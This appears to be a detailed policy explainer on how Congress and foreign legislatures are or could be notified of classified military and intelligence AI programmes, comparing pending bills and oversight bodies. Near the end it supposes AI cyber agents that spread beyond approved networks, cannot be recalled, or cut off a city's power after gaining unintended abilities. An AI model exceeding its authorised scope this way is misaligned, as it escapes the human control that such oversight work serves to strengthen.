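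For secret weapons, Patell and Guest would bar "waived" status for any AI-derived special access programme, so that the full committees would see everything in the Pentagon's reports. In a stronger version of their proposal, Congress would write the ban into section 119 for certain kinds of AI-derived weapon.

If engineers use AI to help design most new weapons, most could count as "AI-derived", and the ban could end waived status almost entirely. The ban could also achieve very little, because waivers apply only to annual reports that the Pentagon may no longer have to send. Congress would probably have to restore the reporting requirement before it mattered who could see the reports in full.

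Patell and Guest also warn that a rival might read new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close, and speed up its own work or even attack. They think the benefits probably outweigh this risk. A rival could at least read the new law, though it couldn't check whether the President was obeying it.

They also want Congress to require consultation before a President uses force against a foreign state, but they warn that the requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as combat "involving members of the armed forces" that lasts more than a week. That definition could miss an AI-run first strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

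### The Anthropic dispute

The bills in Congress followed a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over a contract. After Defense Secretary Hegseth's "any lawful use" order of January 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that the law already governed both uses and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation.

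The argument escalated in February. President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Basumallik and colleagues note that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, featured prominently in the dispute.

The Pentagon could reasonably argue that Anthropic should not decide the limits on military use of its model, because nobody elected the company and a competitor could sell the military a similar model without those limits. But if the limits were not in a company's contract, they would come from a directive that the Pentagon writes and can waive for itself. No existing notice rule clearly required officials to tell Congress that they were asking companies to remove such limits.

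### Five days after a waiver

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) on 17 March 2026. The bill would put versions of both disputed limits into law. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to kill with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". It would also bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

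The Secretary of Defense could waive only the limit on autonomous weapons. He would have to certify in writing to the defence committees that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver, and that the weapon was no more likely than trained human operators to act against the commander's intent. A waiver would last up to a year, and renewing it would require a new certification. These rules would address Basumallik and colleagues' concern about waivers that outlast the original estimate without anyone telling Congress.

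Congress would receive notice within five days of a waiver to develop a weapon, a waiver to deploy it, or a substantial change to a weapon that already had a waiver. For example, if the Secretary signed a waiver on 1 March to deploy an armed drone that hunts for rocket launchers by itself, notice would be due by 6 March. The current rule for waivers of the Pentagon's review process allows until 31 March. If a contractor replaced the drone's software in June and the drone began to choose targets very differently, Congress would receive a second notice within five days. No existing rule on autonomous weapons requires notice of such a change.

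The notice would also contain much more than the current one, including test results, where and when the military planned to use the weapon, how operators could switch it off, and how the Pentagon would monitor it. Most of this would be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed.

Drones that match human operators' error rate can still make more mistakes if they attack more often. Suppose a trained crew and the drones each make a mistake in one attack out of 200. A crew that attacks twice a day would make a mistake about every 100 days. If the drones made 40 attacks a day, they would make one about every five days and still meet the standard.

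In June, Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, proposed a looser version in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It also sets a five-day deadline for the Pentagon to report the reasons for the waiver, its duration, the weapon, the safeguards and the expected mission. But Barrett's rule covers only "offensive" lethal force. The Secretary could waive it whenever he found an imminent threat to national security, with no test of the weapon's error rate, no limit on the waiver's length and no new notice if the weapon changed.

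Both versions depend on the word "appropriate". Patel points out that Directive 3000.09, which uses the same wording, doesn't explain what is appropriate or who decides. The Pentagon already insists that people remain in control of critical decisions. If it took the same view of the drone, it would not need a waiver and Congress would receive no notice. Under either rule, Congress would receive notice only if a Secretary admitted in writing that a weapon lacked appropriate human judgment, which few would want to do.

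The Pentagon is likely to object that such rules would slow it down. In an AI strategy that Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A letter sent five days after a waiver would not cause any delay, but Slotkin's requirement for realistic test results would, because the Pentagon would need those results before it could honestly certify the weapon. In wartime, that delay could keep a useful weapon from troops who needed it, although the tests might reveal that the weapon attacked the wrong targets.

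### Fifteen days before deployment

Senator Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, goes further than Slotkin's. According to her office's summary, the Secretary would have to designate certain uses of AI as "high-consequence", including those for nuclear weapons, lethal targeting, domestic surveillance and cyber operations. An Under Secretary of Defense or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each system in writing, after realistic tests and a legal review.

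The Pentagon would then notify the defence committees 15 days before deployment. In extraordinary circumstances, it could notify them up to 48 hours after first deployment. This exception addresses much of the Pentagon's objection about speed, but it could become routine because the Secretary would decide which circumstances were extraordinary.

A second set of proposed rules would give companies that supply the Pentagon with frontier AI 72 hours to report a security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report "concerning" behaviour by a model. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress. If the company's deadline ran from when it discovered the problem, Congress would hear within ten days of a breach being discovered and within 14 days for concerning behaviour.

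On that basis, Congress would have been told of an incident like the one in Australia's Medicare portal by 22 August 2026 if it counted as a security breach, or by 26 August if it counted as concerning behaviour. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The incident rule has a gap on classified networks, where the company may be unable to see what its model is doing and the Pentagon might discover a problem first. As the summary describes the rule, the seven days for telling Congress start when the Pentagon receives a contractor's report. Congress should apply the same deadline when the Pentagon discovers the problem itself.

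Gillibrand would also generally ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions for uses such as intercepting missiles. For any other autonomous weapon, the Secretary would have to ask Congress for a joint resolution of approval, which would last three years. The weapon would stay in storage if Congress did nothing, whereas under the other proposals it would go ahead. Because the President signs joint resolutions, this would also avoid the problem the Supreme Court found in 1983 with letting Congress cancel executive decisions on its own.

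The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in connection with the Anthropic case that policy must not be so broad that it bans AI in defence more generally. It cited analysing combat needs and detecting security breaches as useful applications. This is a fair concern about a general ban on autonomous weapons, though Gillibrand's exceptions for cybersecurity and local defence address some of it. Because the 15-day notice would not ban anything, the warning is a weak argument against it.

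### The defence and intelligence bills for 2027

Congress passes most of its rules on these subjects through two yearly bills, one for defence and one for intelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee sent its bill, S. 4615, to the full Senate on 20 May 2026 and published a report explaining it on 5 August. By July, the House and Senate had each drafted a version of the defence bill. Congress can still change or drop any provision in these drafts before it passes a final text. Any bill it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, has to start again, including Slotkin's and Gillibrand's.

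Section 705 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) comes closest to a general rule of prior notice for AI. Every 180 days, the Director of National Intelligence would report any "novel use" of AI that an agency was considering for the following year. A use would be novel if it was missing from the agency's inventory of AI uses, broke a restriction in that inventory, or counted as "high-impact" under executive branch policies. The classified report would set out the purpose, risks, safeguards, testing and expected extra costs. The requirement would expire in October 2032.

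Reports under section 705 would tell members about a tool while they could still influence it, but could miss a use that an agency considered and adopted between two reports. If the Director reported on 1 March, the next report would be due on 28 August. If an agency thought of a new use on 10 March and adopted it on 1 May, the first report could not have included it. By the second, the agency would no longer be "considering" the use, so it might not have to report it at all. Section 705 also does not stop an agency from using a tool it has not reported.

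The committee could have asked for more, as it did elsewhere in the same bill. The Director would have 48 hours to report a decision to cut intelligence sharing with Ukraine, Israel or Taiwan. The committees would also receive an assessment at least 90 days before the government licensed the export of advanced AI chips or model weights, which is firmer advance notice than they would get of US intelligence agencies' own use of AI.

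The reports required by section 705 could become long lists that nobody reads, because agencies consider many ideas they never adopt. The bill also repeals requirements for some older reports and briefings that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. A shorter notice for each important new tool might be more useful than another periodic report.

Other sections would give Congress information without requiring notice of individual uses. The Director would have 180 days to report on how intelligence agencies use AI to help choose targets for lethal attacks, including how much autonomy the tools have and whether a person must check their results. The agencies would also have to track security incidents involving their AI systems, but section 703 doesn't require them to send those records to Congress.

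In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026), the committee complained that "siloes between Title 10 and Title 50 special access programs" hinder oversight of space programmes, and it proposed a yearly space briefing with no restrictions on secret programmes. The same division would affect an AI system shared by the military and the intelligence agencies, but the committee did not propose a similar briefing for AI.

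The defence drafts concentrate on what the Pentagon's policy should contain. As Basumallik and colleagues describe them, the House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous weapons policy and require it to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the weapons' use of force. The Senate version sets much more detailed rules but doesn't address the existing waiver process, so it is unclear whether waivers would still be allowed. The drafts also cover how AI incidents are reported within the department, which is separate from notifying Congress.

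Basumallik and colleagues suggest any detailed rules should expire after one or two years, so Congress has to revisit them. That would suit a fast-moving technology, but it would also give opponents a regular chance to let the rules lapse.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Content | If no notice comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeks | President approves a high-risk tool | "Short period" after signing | Certain committees | The tool, its users, its legality and risks | No stated penalty, but use without a signature would be unlawful |
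| Malik and colleagues | Authorisation of an autonomous cyber weapon | 72 hours after | Intelligence committees | Proof of review, targets, side effects | A separate duty to report |
| Patell and Guest, covert action | A covert action without prior notice | A fixed period, not chosen | Intelligence committees, and others if force is involved | As now | Nothing new |
| Patell and Guest, secret programmes | Reports on AI-derived programmes | As now | Full committees | No details held back | Nothing new |
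| Slotkin | Waiver, or a substantial change to a waived weapon | 5 days after | Congress, including the defence committees | Reasons, tests, safeguards, place and time of use | No stated penalty, but a waiver requires certification |
| Barrett | Waiver | 5 days after | Congress, including the defence committees | Reasons, duration, weapon, safeguards, mission | No stated penalty |
| Gillibrand, deployment | Deployment of a high-consequence system | 15 days before, or 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances | Defence committees | Not specified in the summary | No penalty in the summary |
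| Gillibrand, incidents | A contractor's report of a breach or bad behaviour | 7 days after the report | Congress | Not specified in the summary | No penalty in the summary |
| Senate intelligence bill, section 705 | An agency considers a novel use | Every 180 days | Intelligence committees | Purpose, risks, testing, costs | No stated penalty |

Congress could enforce notice requirements more firmly by withholding money until it is notified, as it already does for the intelligence agencies' new controlled access programmes. A similar condition on AI systems would give an agency's budget officials their own reason to check that the notice had been sent. The White House might call this unconstitutional, as the Justice Department did in 1989 when Congress considered a similar condition for covert action. That argument would be much harder to make about buying or training a model, because neither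 involves secret diplomacy or operations abroad.

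## Can legislatures outside the United States receive notice of a secret AI operation?

Some legislatures can, but usually only if the government chooses to tell them. British, Australian and Canadian ministers have no clear legal duty to tell legislators about a particular secret operation while it is running. The German government has a duty to inform legislators but can sometimes refuse, and French law appears to keep current operations from legislators altogether. The same rules apply whether a person or an AI system carries out the operation.

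### Six oversight bodies compared

Malik and colleagues, who proposed the 72-hour notice for autonomous cyber weapons, checked which legislatures could receive such a notice under existing law. They compared the US intelligence committees with one oversight body each in the United Kingdom, Australia, Germany, France and India. They scored each body on five features: a legal right to classified material, the power to compel evidence, closed meetings, the ability to publish findings, and authority over AI or cyber operations.

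Five of the six bodies have some legal right to secret material and can meet in private. The sixth, India's defence committee, has no such right and cannot meet in private. Malik and colleagues found that the laws giving these bodies access to secrets often exclude particular operations. They concluded that at most one of the six, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive notice of a particular operation in progress. This applies only to operations under Title 50, where the covert action rule normally requires notice beforehand.

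They explain the pattern as a bargain in which governments agreed to share secrets if legislators promised not to second-guess ongoing operations. This is plausible, but they offer no historical evidence of such a bargain.

The scores are also the authors' own. As a check, they had a language model answer the same five questions, plus a sixth on whether each body may lawfully receive material on a current or planned operation, in three separate runs. All three runs agreed on 30 of the 36 answers, and overall agreement was 0.82 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on the power to compel evidence was poor, at 0.24. The model's answers exactly matched the authors' scores in only 53% of cases, mostly because the authors scored more generously.

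On the sixth question, all three runs answered "yes" for the United States, "partial" for Germany and "no" for the other four. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be, because runs of the same model are likely to repeat the same mistakes. The unanimous "no" for the United Kingdom appears to be wrong.

### Three routes in British law

The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both Houses of Parliament. Section 2 of the UK Parliament's *Justice and Security Act 2013* (2013) lets it consider a particular operational matter in any of three situations:

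- the committee and the Prime Minister are both satisfied that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation and is of significant national interest
- the Prime Minister has asked the committee to consider it
- the committee considers only information that the agencies or a government department have volunteered

Malik and colleagues discuss only the first of these, which is the only one that excludes current operations. In July 2025 the committee corrected a former defence secretary, Ben Wallace, on this point. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (2025) said that it might have no right to require information on current operations, but that it could look at them with ministers' agreement and had done so "on numerous occasions". The committee has an interest in making its remit sound broad, but the statute supports its claim.

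Suppose Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive cyber operations, runs an AI agent inside a hostile state's military network from 1 March to 30 June. Malik and colleagues say a memorandum agreed with the Prime Minister brings the force within the remit of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. A minister could therefore lawfully tell the committee about the operation on 2 March, while it was still under way.

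The minister could also say nothing. If the committee heard about the agent another way, it could not demand details unless the Prime Minister asked it to look into the matter. Even after 30 June, it would need the Prime Minister to agree that the operation was over and important enough to examine. The Prime Minister therefore largely controls the committee's scrutiny of operations, as Malik and colleagues say, although they are wrong that the committee cannot be told.

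### Australia's bar, and a new way round it

Australian law is stricter. According to the Parliament of Australia's page *Role of the Committee*, the functions of its joint committee on intelligence and security do not include reviewing particular operations, whether past, current or proposed. This exclusion covers the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency that would conduct an offensive cyber operation, so the committee could not review the 1 March operation even years later.

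Australia's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025*, whose main provisions took effect on 4 June 2026, left this bar in place. Malik and colleagues do not mention that the Act also lets the committee ask the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent watchdog, to inquire into the legality and propriety of an agency's operational activities, even if the committee could not review the matter itself. Senator Raff Ciccone, the committee's chair, said in a PJCIS media release that members could raise concerns "that may warrant review of particular operations".

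The committee may not get an answer. The Inspector-General can decline to inquire, and must tell the committee so. After an inquiry, the Inspector-General and the head of the agency concerned must agree that the written response would not harm security or reveal operationally sensitive information. The agency head can therefore block the response, although the committee would learn why it had received nothing. Members also have to hear about an operation before they can ask for an inquiry into it.

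Australia has also created a second committee, the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Defence, which Malik and colleagues did not score. It dates from 13 March 2026 and can receive classified information, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Parliament passes legislation to establish Defence committee* (2026). One of its functions, according to the Parliament of Australia, is "to examine and be appraised of war or warlike operations, including ongoing conflicts". If Australian forces used autonomous drones in a war, the committee could learn of their use during the fighting.

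In a memorandum on conventions for armed conflict, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet wrote that the government "will facilitate appropriate briefings" to the relevant committee on significant military operations. This convention sets no deadline, and ministers decide what is appropriate. Under the bill described in the Parliamentary Library's *Defence Amendment (Parliamentary Joint Committee on Defence) Bill 2025*, the committee cannot require anyone to disclose protected information without a minister's authorisation.

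It is less clear whether the defence committee could hear about a cyber operation by the Signals Directorate. The committee may ask the agency's head for a briefing related to the committee's own functions, but it must not do anything about a matter "within the functions" of the intelligence committee. Read literally, that restriction does not cover particular operations, because reviewing them is not one of the intelligence committee's functions. But Parliament probably did not intend the defence committee to take up what it had kept from the intelligence committee, and a government that wanted to refuse a briefing would surely argue this.

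### How Canada postpones a review

Canada's rule is the most useful model for AI because it delays scrutiny of a current operation without ruling it out. The *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017) created a committee of a chair and up to ten other members from both chambers. The committee can review any national security or intelligence activity by a government department, and the Act counts the armed forces as a department. The same committee can therefore examine an AI agent run by the military or by an intelligence agency.

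Under section 8, the responsible minister can stop a review only if the activity is an ongoing operation and the minister determines that the review would harm national security. The minister must tell the committee the decision and the reasons for it. The minister must also tell the committee that the review can go ahead once he or she determines that it would no longer be harmful or learns that the activity has ended.

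If Canadian forces ran the agent from the British example, and the committee proposed a review after hearing about it in April, the minister could postpone the review on 20 April and explain why. The agent would finish on 30 June. If officials told the minister on 2 July that it had finished, the minister would then have to tell the committee that it could begin the review, though the Act sets no deadline for telling the committee.

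The minister's decision is final. The committee cannot challenge it in court but can record its dissatisfaction in a report. Its annual report must also state how many times ministers blocked a review in this way that year, so the public can see whether an exception meant for rare cases has become routine.

The committee might still start work without important documents. Under section 16, a minister can refuse to hand over "special operational information", a category defined in Canada's secrecy law, if providing it would harm national security. The minister must again give the committee reasons, and must also send them to a separate watchdog, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency. Some other material, such as cabinet secrets and the identities of confidential sources, is never available to the committee.

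Section 8 limits only what the committee may review. It does not stop a minister from telling members that an operation exists, and a minister would find it hard to give reasons for postponing a review without revealing that much. Malik and colleagues base their reform on this distinction between notice and review. A government would have to send the committee its authorisation of an autonomous system within 72 hours, and the minister could then postpone only the committee's review of the decision. Legislators would have a dated record of what the government had approved, and could return to it when the operation ended.

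Malik and colleagues write that Canada has already drafted this scheme except for "the notification limb", but the missing part is the most important. Nobody has to tell the committee that an operation has begun. Ministers must provide information "in a timely manner", but only when the committee requests it. If members never heard about the agent, they would not propose a review, the minister would not have to give reasons, and the operation would not appear in the annual count.

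Postponement also works badly for a system that runs continuously. An agent that waited inside a foreign network for five years would arguably be one ongoing operation, so the minister could give reasons once and postpone a review for all five years. A 180-day review like the one for Gang of Eight findings would improve Canada's law.

### Germany and France

According to Malik and colleagues, who is told about an operation in Germany depends on who runs it. The parliamentary control panel oversees the foreign, domestic and military intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units. The government must inform the panel, though it can decline if the information falls within the core of the executive's own responsibility. The panel might therefore hear about an AI agent run by the foreign intelligence service, but the same agent would be outside its remit if a military cyber unit ran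 it.

A German legislator might still be told, because the study scored only one German body and a defence committee might have other rights. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist might describe the panel's authority over the armed forces differently, and that they have not seen the German or French provisions applied to a military cyber operation.

The French exclusion is considered the widest. The parliamentary delegation on intelligence cannot be told about current operations or the instructions the authorities have given about them. A notice that an AI agent had been approved would report such an instruction, so the exclusion would cover it.

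### Does a bar on reviewing an operation also bar a notice?

Malik and colleagues' count depends on the assumption that a body barred from reviewing particular operations is also barred from receiving notice of them. They reason that a notice concerns a particular operation. But a committee can learn that an operation exists without investigating it or judging whether it was wise.

The Australian rules treat reviewing an operation and receiving information about it as separate matters. One provision excludes reviewing particular operations from the intelligence committee's functions, and another forbids the committee to *require* operationally sensitive information. Neither expressly forbids an agency to volunteer it. New Zealand's rules are similar. According to the Christchurch Royal Commission of Inquiry's *14.1 Overview*, New Zealand's intelligence committee may not inquire into operationally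 sensitive matters, but under separate sections the agency's head or the Prime Minister can allow it to receive sensitive information.

However, a committee created by statute has only the functions in that statute, so one could reasonably argue that briefing it on something it may not review serves no lawful purpose. An official who gave the briefing might also worry about breaking secrecy laws. This leaves real doubt about whether Australia's intelligence committee could receive such a briefing. The doubt does not extend to the United Kingdom, where the Act expressly lets the committee consider volunteered information. According to Malik and colleagues, French law excludes the information itself.

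| Body | May the government tell it about a current operation? | Can it demand details? | Must the government tell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK intelligence committee | Yes | Only if the Prime Minister has asked it to look | No |
| Australian intelligence committee | Probably, but the law is unclear | No | No |
| Australian defence committee | Yes, for warlike operations | Protected information only with a minister's authorisation | By convention only |
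| Canadian committee | Yes | Yes, unless a minister postpones the review or refuses | No |
| German control panel | Yes, for the intelligence services | Weakly, since the government can refuse | Yes, with exceptions |
| French delegation | No, on Malik and colleagues' reading | No | No |
| US intelligence committees | Yes | Yes | Yes, for covert action |

"At most one" is therefore roughly right for the bodies a government *must* tell, though Germany's partly qualifies as a second, but it is too low for those a government *may* tell. These clearly include the UK committee, as well as the Canadian one, which was not among the six. Existing law already allows a British minister to report an AI operation to the UK committee.

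A notice might be useful even to a committee that could not review the operation. If Australia's intelligence committee learned that an AI agent was inside a foreign network, it could ask the Inspector-General to check, while the agent was still running, whether the operation was lawful.

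## Should Congress be told before or after the fact?

Officials should usually tell Congress before a classified AI programme starts and again before they first use the resulting system, because they plan both steps well ahead and members can still influence the decisions. They can report accidents only afterwards. If a system reacts in seconds, officials can tell Congress in advance what they have allowed it to do, but not each action it will take.

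How much a notice is worth also depends on what members can do once they have it.

### What members can do with a notice

The simplest response is to object in private, to the officials giving the briefing or to the President. The Congressional Research Service reports that some observers believe an administration would think carefully before starting a covert action opposed by the congressional leaders it had consulted. But officials can also hear the objection and proceed anyway.

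Members have more influence over money. The Gang of Eight could urge the intelligence committees not to refill the CIA's reserve fund for covert action, but they would first have to tell the committees about the action they opposed.

Congress can refuse new money much more easily than it can take back money it has already approved. A majority in one chamber is enough to refuse new money. To stop approved spending, Congress normally has to pass a law, which the President can veto. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Lawyer up’* (2026) reports that after Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, President Trump said he would send their bills back with "a nice stamp veto". The Irish Times' *Democrats signal plan to investigate corruption claims against Trump administration* (2026) reports that Democrats had won 258 House seats, with four races still undecided. If every member voted, overriding a veto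 would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

Committees can question officials in closed hearings and subpoena testimony or documents. The majority controls both powers. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) reported that Democrats would be able to subpoena records and compel people to testify in the new Congress.

Trump sought to pre-emptively limit congressional requests for information in an executive order on 20 November. It asserted that members need "a valid legislative purpose" and that their requests must not interfere with the central work of the executive branch. The order applies to federal contractors as well as agencies, so it could cover the companies that supply AI models. Representative Jamie Raskin, who will chair the House Judiciary Committee, told CNN that the order had "all the force of an inter-office memo".

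Raskin is right that an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the existing duties to notify Congress remain in force. But officials who followed the order could force a committee to go to court for each document, and a lawsuit can easily last longer than a training run. This makes automatic notice more valuable, because members get it without having to request it or win a lawsuit.

As a last resort, a member of Congress can reveal a secret in a speech, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the Constitution protected the reading, but not his arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers.

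A senator could describe a classified AI programme on the Senate floor without going to prison, but the Senate could censure or expel the senator, and officials would probably share less with Congress afterwards. Senators also have an authorised route through the Senate intelligence committee, which can vote to publish classified information and, if the President objects, can ask the full Senate to decide.

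### Rules, skills and empty briefings

According to critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service, members of the Gang of Eight cannot take notes, ask their lawyers for advice or discuss what they hear with committee colleagues. Supporters of the arrangement reply that these members can still take their concerns to the President or use the budget. Both descriptions can be true, because a member may be free to raise a concern but lack the help needed to work out what it should be.

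Briefing leaders without notes or advisers is a particular problem with AI. Suppose officials tell the eight leaders that a cyber agent stayed inside its approved networks in 99% of tests. If the agent makes 5,000 intrusions a year and behaves as it did in the tests, it will leave those networks about 50 times a year. A technical adviser would probably ask what it did on those occasions, but a party leader without one might find the 99% figure reassuring and not think to ask.

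Officials can also hold a briefing that tells members very little. In 2026 the law required the Pentagon to give the Senate Armed Services Committee a classified update on its National Defense Strategy by 15 September. The Pentagon may have met the deadline, but senators from both parties complained that the official who came, Elbridge Colby, did not provide the update, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*. Kevin Cramer, a Republican, called the session "just sort of dodge and punt", though another Republican, Jim Banks, said it had answered all his questions.

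Deeks also warns, in Patel's summary of her book, that legislators may not know whether officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. In a similar case in 2026, the military was reportedly preparing to intercept a Chinese ship when officials discovered that the intelligence report behind the operation relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

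The senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defence appropriations panels then asked for investigations by inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they also asked about a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system had reportedly used old map data. They cited public reports for both incidents, which suggests that they did not have enough facts, even though they held some of the best-informed posts in Congress. They may still have received a classified briefing, which they could not have quoted in a public letter.

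Patel also relays the explanation that oversight is weak because members may not want to do much of it. Both parties tend to see AI as essential to competing with China, so a member who slows down a secret programme risks looking soft on China.

### The October 2026 letter

Members of the minority party also have very little power to compel anyone to provide the information they ask for. On 28 October 2026, Raskin and Representative Robert Garcia wrote to President Trump about reports that he had spent hours using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. They were then the ranking members of the House Judiciary and Oversight committees. Trump had reportedly asked Grok in December 2025 how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, a few weeks before American forces did so.

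House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) complained in a letter that Trump had consulted Grok, but not Congress, about Venezuela. They also argued that the President's questions and the chatbot's answers were official records that he had to preserve. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that Grok determined the decision to capture Maduro.

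Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. They wanted it to cover subjects including contracts with AI companies, cybersecurity, access to the data and any past incidents that raised concerns (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). A White House official told Politico that the administration keeps all the records the law requires, which answered only a small part of the request.

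No notice rule clearly entitled them to this information. Neither of their committees is an intelligence or defence committee, and asking a chatbot for advice is not a covert action or a military operation. They were also writing almost ten months after the raid, so they could at most hope to preserve the records and improve the safeguards. The election on 3 November strengthened their position, because Raskin will be able to follow up with a subpoena once he becomes chair.

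### The case for telling Congress first

The main argument for prior notice is that members can still change the decision. They might know that an ally would be furious about an operation, or that a similar programme failed ten years ago. When Congress created the Gang of Eight option in 1980, it wrote that consulting the leaders would "share the President's burden on difficult decisions".

Prior notice is most valuable when officials cannot undo what they are about to do. They can cancel a training run and delete the model. But if a cyber agent has copied itself onto thousands of foreign computers, its operators may be unable to recall it, and if the enemy has captured a copy, they cannot take back what the enemy learns from it. A briefing two days after such an operation would be too late for members to discuss whether it should go ahead, though they could still discuss the next one.

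Officials may also plan more carefully if they know they must explain themselves to sceptical outsiders before they act. This effect is plausible but very hard to measure, because plans that officials drop before a briefing usually stay secret.

Many briefings change little because members have no veto, often lack expertise and are easy to ignore. An opponent of prior notice could cite this as a reason to brief members later, but they would then have the same limits and fewer options. These limits are a better argument for letting members bring expert staff.

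A more troubling objection is that early notice makes members complicit. If a member hears about a programme and doesn't object, the administration can later say that Congress knew and accepted it. President George W. Bush made this sort of claim about the NSA surveillance briefings, and two of the members involved disputed it.

Some members may prefer to be told after the fact, when they can criticise a failure without sharing the blame. Late notice protects them better than it protects the public. Congress could weaken this incentive by stating in law that silence is not consent, and by requiring agencies to keep members' written objections with the original notice. Some of the incentive would remain, because a member who never filed an objection would look more like a supporter.

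### The case for telling Congress afterwards

Supporters of later notice can argue that some operations are too urgent to delay. If hostages are about to die, a rescue team should not have to wait while officials track down eight members of Congress who may be in different cities. But this justifies late notice only when the decision itself is sudden, so it would not justify late notice of an operation like the Maduro raid, which took months to prepare.

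The risk of leaks is a stronger argument for telling Congress afterwards. Suppose 300 officials, soldiers and engineers know about an operation. Telling the Gang of Eight would add less than 3% to that number, while telling both intelligence committees and their staff might add 80 people, an increase of more than a quarter. Politicians also talk to journalists more often than engineers do, and may have a political reason to reveal a plan they dislike.

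Leaving Congress out does not remove the risk of leaks, though. In April 2026 prosecutors charged an American soldier with using classified information to profit from bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. According to House Judiciary Committee Democrats, he bet on Maduro's removal, the operation that Trump said Congress might have leaked if told in advance.

The damage from a leak also depends on what is leaked. Publishing the date of the Maduro raid in advance could have wrecked it. If a newspaper reported that the NSA was training a model to find submarines, rivals would learn something useful, but the NSA could probably continue the work. The risk of leaks is therefore a good reason to limit notice of an imminent operation, but a weaker reason to hide an entire AI programme from Congress.

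Another argument for telling Congress afterwards is that voters can more easily hold a President accountable for a secret operation if the decision was clearly his. If congressional leaders hear first, they might press for changes that make the operation less likely to succeed, then blame the President when it fails. This argument is reasonable for tactical details, such as which server to attack first, but less convincing for whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a new kind of weapon, because the Constitution gives Congress control of public money.

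Officials know more after they have acted. Before training starts, they can only predict what a model will be able to do, and these predictions are often wrong. A later report can include test results, mistakes and the effects on real targets. This is a strong reason to send Congress a second notice, but it doesn't justify omitting the advance notice.

### Does AI change the balance?

The case for prior notice is stronger for AI training because developers usually need months to buy computing power, prepare the data and train a large model. An agency can hardly claim that it had no time to write to a committee. According to Cumming, the Senate Intelligence Committee explained in 1991 that the duty to report anticipated activities meant telling the committees about "important new program initiatives". A secret project to train a frontier model would seem to fit that description.

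A requirement to tell Congress beforehand could have exceptions. If a foreign AI agent were spreading through American power stations, the government might want to adapt a commercial model within days to hunt it. An emergency rule could let the work begin at once, provided the government told Congress that week.

Automated defence is the opposite case. Suppose an AI agent guarding a military network detects an attack at 2 am, traces it to a foreign server and disables the server four seconds later. Nobody could have told Congress or woken the Secretary of Defense in those four seconds. The important human decision came earlier, when an official gave the agent standing permission to strike back.

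Malik and colleagues point out that this gap between the permission and the attack lets a commander claim not to have known what the system would do. A system that acts this fast may also cause harm before its commander has any warning. A 48-hour notice after each attack would come too late to prevent anything. If the agent disabled 30 servers a day, the committees would also soon stop reading the notices.

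Officials could instead notify Congress before they switched the agent on. They would have to say whether it could act outside American networks, how much damage it could cause and who could stop it. Members would then have prior notice of every attack the agent made, though not of its time or target. They would also have more influence at this point, because changing one rule could affect thousands of later actions.

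Officials could write the permission so broadly that members would learn almost nothing from it. "Respond to attacks on military networks" could cover anything from blocking an intruder to shutting down a foreign telephone company. An expiry date would help, because officials would have to explain what the agent had done before they could renew its permission. Under Malik and colleagues' proposal, an agency might avoid giving notice of this agent at all by calling it purely defensive.

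### One programme over 24 months

Suppose Cyber Command approves a secret programme on 1 January 2028 to train an AI agent that breaks into foreign military networks. The command plans to spend $80 million on preparation in the first six months, then $40 million a month on eight months of training, for a total of $400 million.

Training starts on 1 July 2028. On 1 March 2029, testers find that the agent can also shut down power stations, which nobody had intended. A month later, Cyber Command uses it for the first time, against a foreign army. On 1 July 2029, the agent spreads from the army's network to a civilian power company and cuts off a city's electricity.

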